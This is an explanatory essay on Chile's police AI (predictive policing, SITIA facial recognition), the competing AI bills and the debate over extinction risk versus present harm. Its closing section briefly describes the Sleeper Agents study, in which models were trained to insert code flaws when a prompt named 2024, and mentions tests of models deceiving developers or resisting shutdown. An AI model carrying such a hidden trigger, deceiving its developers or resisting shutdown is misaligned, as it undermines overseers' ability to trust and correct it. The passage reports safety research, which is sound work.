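Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who may be involved. Chile's Urban Crime Prediction System, which University of Chile researchers developed with the national police, the Carabineros, predicts where crime will happen. Buschmann (2022) examined the system in *Sistema predictivo del delito urbano*, written for the research programme that Lara helped coordinate. In her subtitle, she describes the result as "zones of surveillance and control" in the city. People can attract police attention just by living in such a zone or walking through it.

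According to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas*, the Chilean government designed its facial recognition system, SITIA, to find missing people and people with outstanding arrest warrants. It also reads licence plates to identify stolen cars. Carolina Tohá, then interior minister, presented it as Chile's first large-scale use of AI in remote surveillance and stressed that companies and scientists had worked on it with the state.

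Facial recognition software generally turns each face on camera into a set of numbers and compares it with the sets for faces on a watchlist. If two sets are similar enough, the software alerts an operator. Requiring a closer match reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more of the people the police want to find.

Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts when cameras scan crowds. Suppose cameras scan a million people, 100 of them wanted. If the software recognises 90 of those 100 but wrongly matches one in every thousand of the others, it will produce about 1,000 false alerts and 90 correct ones, so roughly eleven out of twelve alerts will be wrong. These are not SITIA's figures, and good software can do much better, but a claim of 99.9% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many people are scanned.

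### Whether safeguards are enough

Supporters of police AI compare it with the officers who would otherwise make the decisions. Diálogo Político's *Inteligencia artificial y seguridad pública en las democracias latinoamericanas* (2025) argues that AI can help correct human bias by basing decisions on objective data, which could make them fairer and more transparent. The article concedes that Latin American governments have proceeded by trial and error, but describes several of their projects as encouraging. According to País Digital (2025), Carolina Leitao, then Chile's undersecretary for crime prevention, told a security forum in October 2025 that her office was moving from reacting to crime to predicting it, and pointed to its "smart" preventive patrols.

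This is a reasonable comparison. An officer who chooses where to patrol on a hunch may be prejudiced, and nobody can audit the hunch. There is also strong public demand for action. Fair Trials' *Inteligencia artificial en la seguridad pública y en el sistema penal* (2024), a critical study of these technologies, acknowledges that violence and impunity drive this pressure on governments. But it argues that states must still protect rights, especially due process, when concern about crime is legitimate. For example, if police stop someone because of a false match, that person needs a way to find out about the match and challenge it.

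The weakest part of the supporters' case is the phrase "objective data". Police records show only the crimes that people reported or officers noticed. This can create a feedback loop like the one Valderrama feared in the child alert system, with patrols recording more offences wherever the software sends them. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, tested this by running a commercial crime prediction algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to poorer and non-white neighbourhoods, although survey data suggested drug use was much more evenly spread across the city. The problem is probably smaller for crimes like car theft, which victims tend to report wherever they live.

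There is also evidence that forecasts can help reduce crime. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared Los Angeles patrols that followed an algorithm with patrols that followed human analysts' maps. The algorithm's patrols were associated with an average 7.4% fall in crime, while the analysts' had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had a stake in the company that sold the software, and the result may not hold in Santiago.

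A similar trial in Chile could settle much of the argument about effectiveness. The police could randomly assign patrols to follow either the software or officers' judgement, then measure crime using victim surveys as well as police records. For SITIA, the government could publish how many alerts were wrong, which groups they affected and what happened to the people police stopped.

More accurate facial recognition would not remove every objection, though. In November 2025, Derechos Digitales sent a UN special rapporteur *Uso de sistemas de reconocimiento facial y ciberpatrullaje en contextos de protesta* (2025), its paper on facial recognition and police monitoring of the internet during protests. The rapporteur had asked how such surveillance discourages people from assembling. People who expect a camera to identify them may stay at home, and a more accurate camera gives them more reason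 to. This is close to Lara's argument that some measures restrict expression without deleting anything.

A law could reduce the danger by limiting watchlists to missing people and those wanted for serious crimes, and by forbidding searches at demonstrations. Its protection would depend on courts enforcing it, and the judge's approval of the police operation in the Huracán case is a reason for caution. Surveys could show how many people avoid protests because of cameras, but how much of that a society should accept in return for catching more suspects is a political question.

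Derechos Digitales was still making the human rights case in October 2026, when legislators from across the Americas met in Chile to discuss organised crime and violence.

### Chile's AI bill

The bill before the Chilean Congress would regulate some of these systems directly. It combines two proposals, the first from 2023, and takes its basic design from the European Union's AI law. The more harm a system could do, the more duties the bill would place on whoever develops or uses it. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* lists four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk and no evident risk.

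The bill would ban systems at the top risk level, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. It would strictly limit AI in education, employment, health and public order. It would also create an authority to audit high-risk systems and issue fines of up to 20,000 UTM, a Chilean unit that rises with inflation. The maximum fine was worth about US$1.4 million in December 2026, which is minor for the largest technology firms but serious for a small company.

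It would also ban real-time facial recognition in public spaces, with narrow exceptions. SITIA's future would depend largely on those exceptions. The European law lets police use the technology to look for missing people and suspects in certain serious crimes, usually with prior authorisation. Similar exceptions in Chile could allow part of what SITIA does now, but probably not a search for everyone with an outstanding warrant.

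President José Antonio Kast's government wants a different law. In August 2026 his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill inherited from Gabriel Boric's government "incongruent", according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). She objected to its focus on bans and risk prevention, and looked instead to the United States and Singapore. A Senate committee waited for her replacement text. When it did not arrive, the committee voted unanimously in early November to approve the existing bill in general terms, and set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments.

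Disagreement within the government may have been one reason for the delay. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported that the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress had technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft. One dispute was over a plan to let technology companies deduct the full cost of their investments from taxable income at once, which would have reduced tax revenue in the short term.

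The government filed its text on 4 December. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes a law that would let people develop and use AI without prior authorisation and leave penalties to other laws. The government left tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works for later debate. Senators therefore have two very different models to choose from, neither of which has become law.

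Lara does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill. His closest statement came in the joint interview, where he and Venturini called for laws requiring the largest technology companies to put human rights above commercial interests. That suggests he would prefer binding duties to the government's approach, but it does not commit him to the bill's four levels or to any particular ban.

### Whether binding rules hold back innovation

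Lincolao argues that a country has to build and test AI to have any influence over it. In Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), she said she wanted to enable experimentation at every level, and that a country which only observes is "a passenger". Critics of strict regulation can also argue that paperwork costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs Google, and that foreign companies may delay products in a market as small as Chile's. Lawmakers may also misjudge which uses are dangerous, since they have to define the categories before they know how people will use the technology.

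Faro UDD (2025), from a research centre at Chile's Universidad del Desarrollo, questions the idea that Chile is falling behind in a race to regulate. Of 28 AI-related laws that countries passed in 2023, only two were highly relevant to AI and 18 moderately so. This usefully corrects claims that the whole world was already regulating AI, but the count leaves out the European law passed in 2024.

Derechos Digitales' answer comes from its 2025 study comparing planned and existing AI regulatory sandboxes in Latin America and Europe. These are supervised schemes in which companies test a technology under adapted or relaxed rules. According to Wahnish's summary, the study found a critical lack of human rights impact assessments and exposed the "false dichotomy" between regulation and innovation.

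Lincolao also calls the choice between innovation and safety a false one, but she thinks this means Chile can remove the risk categories without sacrificing safety, whereas Derechos Digitales concludes that a government need not sacrifice rules for innovation. Since both agree that the two goals are compatible, the organisation still has to show that the bill's particular duties are affordable, and the minister has to show that other laws would cover the harms her version leaves out. Chile's data protection law could apply to images of faces, for instance, but it may not help someone who loses a job because of a badly designed hiring tool.

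Sandboxes offer some evidence that supervision can attract investment. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that British financial technology firms raised about 15% more capital after entering one, compared with firms that did not enter. However, regulators chose the participants, and investors may have treated acceptance as a sign of quality. The study also measured only money raised, so it cannot show whether customers were safer. The human rights assessments that Derechos Digitales found missing would help to show that.

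Some critics of the bill do not want less regulation. In December 2025, before Kast took office, two legal scholars and a member of the mathematics faculty at Chile's Catholic University identified tensions and limitations in the bill's design in *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025). Experts in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) warned that the difficulty would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Gandolfi, in *Ley de IA en Chile* (2026), likewise thought the country should look for a model that protects people while developing its own AI capabilities, and warned against regulating too late.

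Comparing Europe with the United States will not settle the dispute, because the two also differ in capital, talent and market size. Following similar Chilean companies before and after a law takes effect would be more informative, if the study recorded what they spend on compliance, which products they abandon and how many people they harm. Congress could require such a review after a few years. Without one, both sides will probably keep citing whichever foreign country supports their position.

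### Extinction risk and present harm

On 2 October 2026, Derechos Digitales published *Ni destructora ni salvadora, lo que hay en medio del mito*, a column about warnings that AI could destroy humanity. Nicole Solano Chavarría, a communications officer, signed it, and there is no indication that Lara helped write it.

Solano Chavarría argues that AI companies have moved from promising salvation to warning of an apocalypse, and that both stories present technology as having a will of its own and an inevitable future. She believes this image of an all-powerful machine helps companies inflate investors' expectations, avoid responsibility and influence regulation. She would rather ask who develops AI and whose interests it serves, and wants democratic rules that deal with the harm AI already does.

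The column has a good point about power. A company that talks about a future superintelligence can draw attention away from a product that is harming people today, and may gain influence by presenting itself as the only expert on the danger. Legislators also have limited time, and a Chilean stopped because of a camera error needs a remedy whatever AI may do in ten years.

But the commercial explanation does not fit everyone who gives these warnings. The column links to news about a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could destroy humanity before 2030. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which is consistent with Solano Chavarría's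 account. But Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, also signed it. A commercial motive is less plausible for an academic, or for someone who gave up a job at one of these companies.

These researchers worry that people could build a very capable system whose behaviour they cannot reliably predict or control. They can hold this concern without believing that AI has a will of its own or that disaster is inevitable. Such a system would still be the result of human decisions, as Solano Chavarría says of all AI. The 2023 statement's call to reduce the risk would make little sense if those decisions could not change the outcome.

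There is some direct evidence on whether such warnings distract people from present harm. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate ones such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public opinion, so legislators and funders could still neglect one problem for the other. Records of parliamentary debates and of government and foundation spending would test that better.

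So far, the Chilean debate gives little support to the fear of distraction. The main pressure to weaken the bill's protections has come from a government that wants more investment and experimentation, and whose science minister has asked people to be less afraid of AI. Some measures would also serve both camps. Independent audits and the power to halt a dangerous system could help a person facing a faulty police tool and reduce the risk of a larger disaster. But the two camps would have to compete for money and attention over more specialised work, such as research on controlling systems far more capable than today's.

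Evidence could narrow the disagreement about extinction too. Tests can show whether advanced models deceive their developers or resist shutdown, and whether training removes that behaviour. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This shows that such training can fail, but not that models would develop hidden aims on their own. Better results in later tests would be reassuring about the models tested, but less so about much more capable ones.

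Lara has no known public position on extinction risk. In their remarks on 2025, he and Venturini warned about governments' support for "high-risk technologies" and the growing power of large technology companies. They are concerned with who controls AI, as the column is, but they do not call fears about AI's future a myth.
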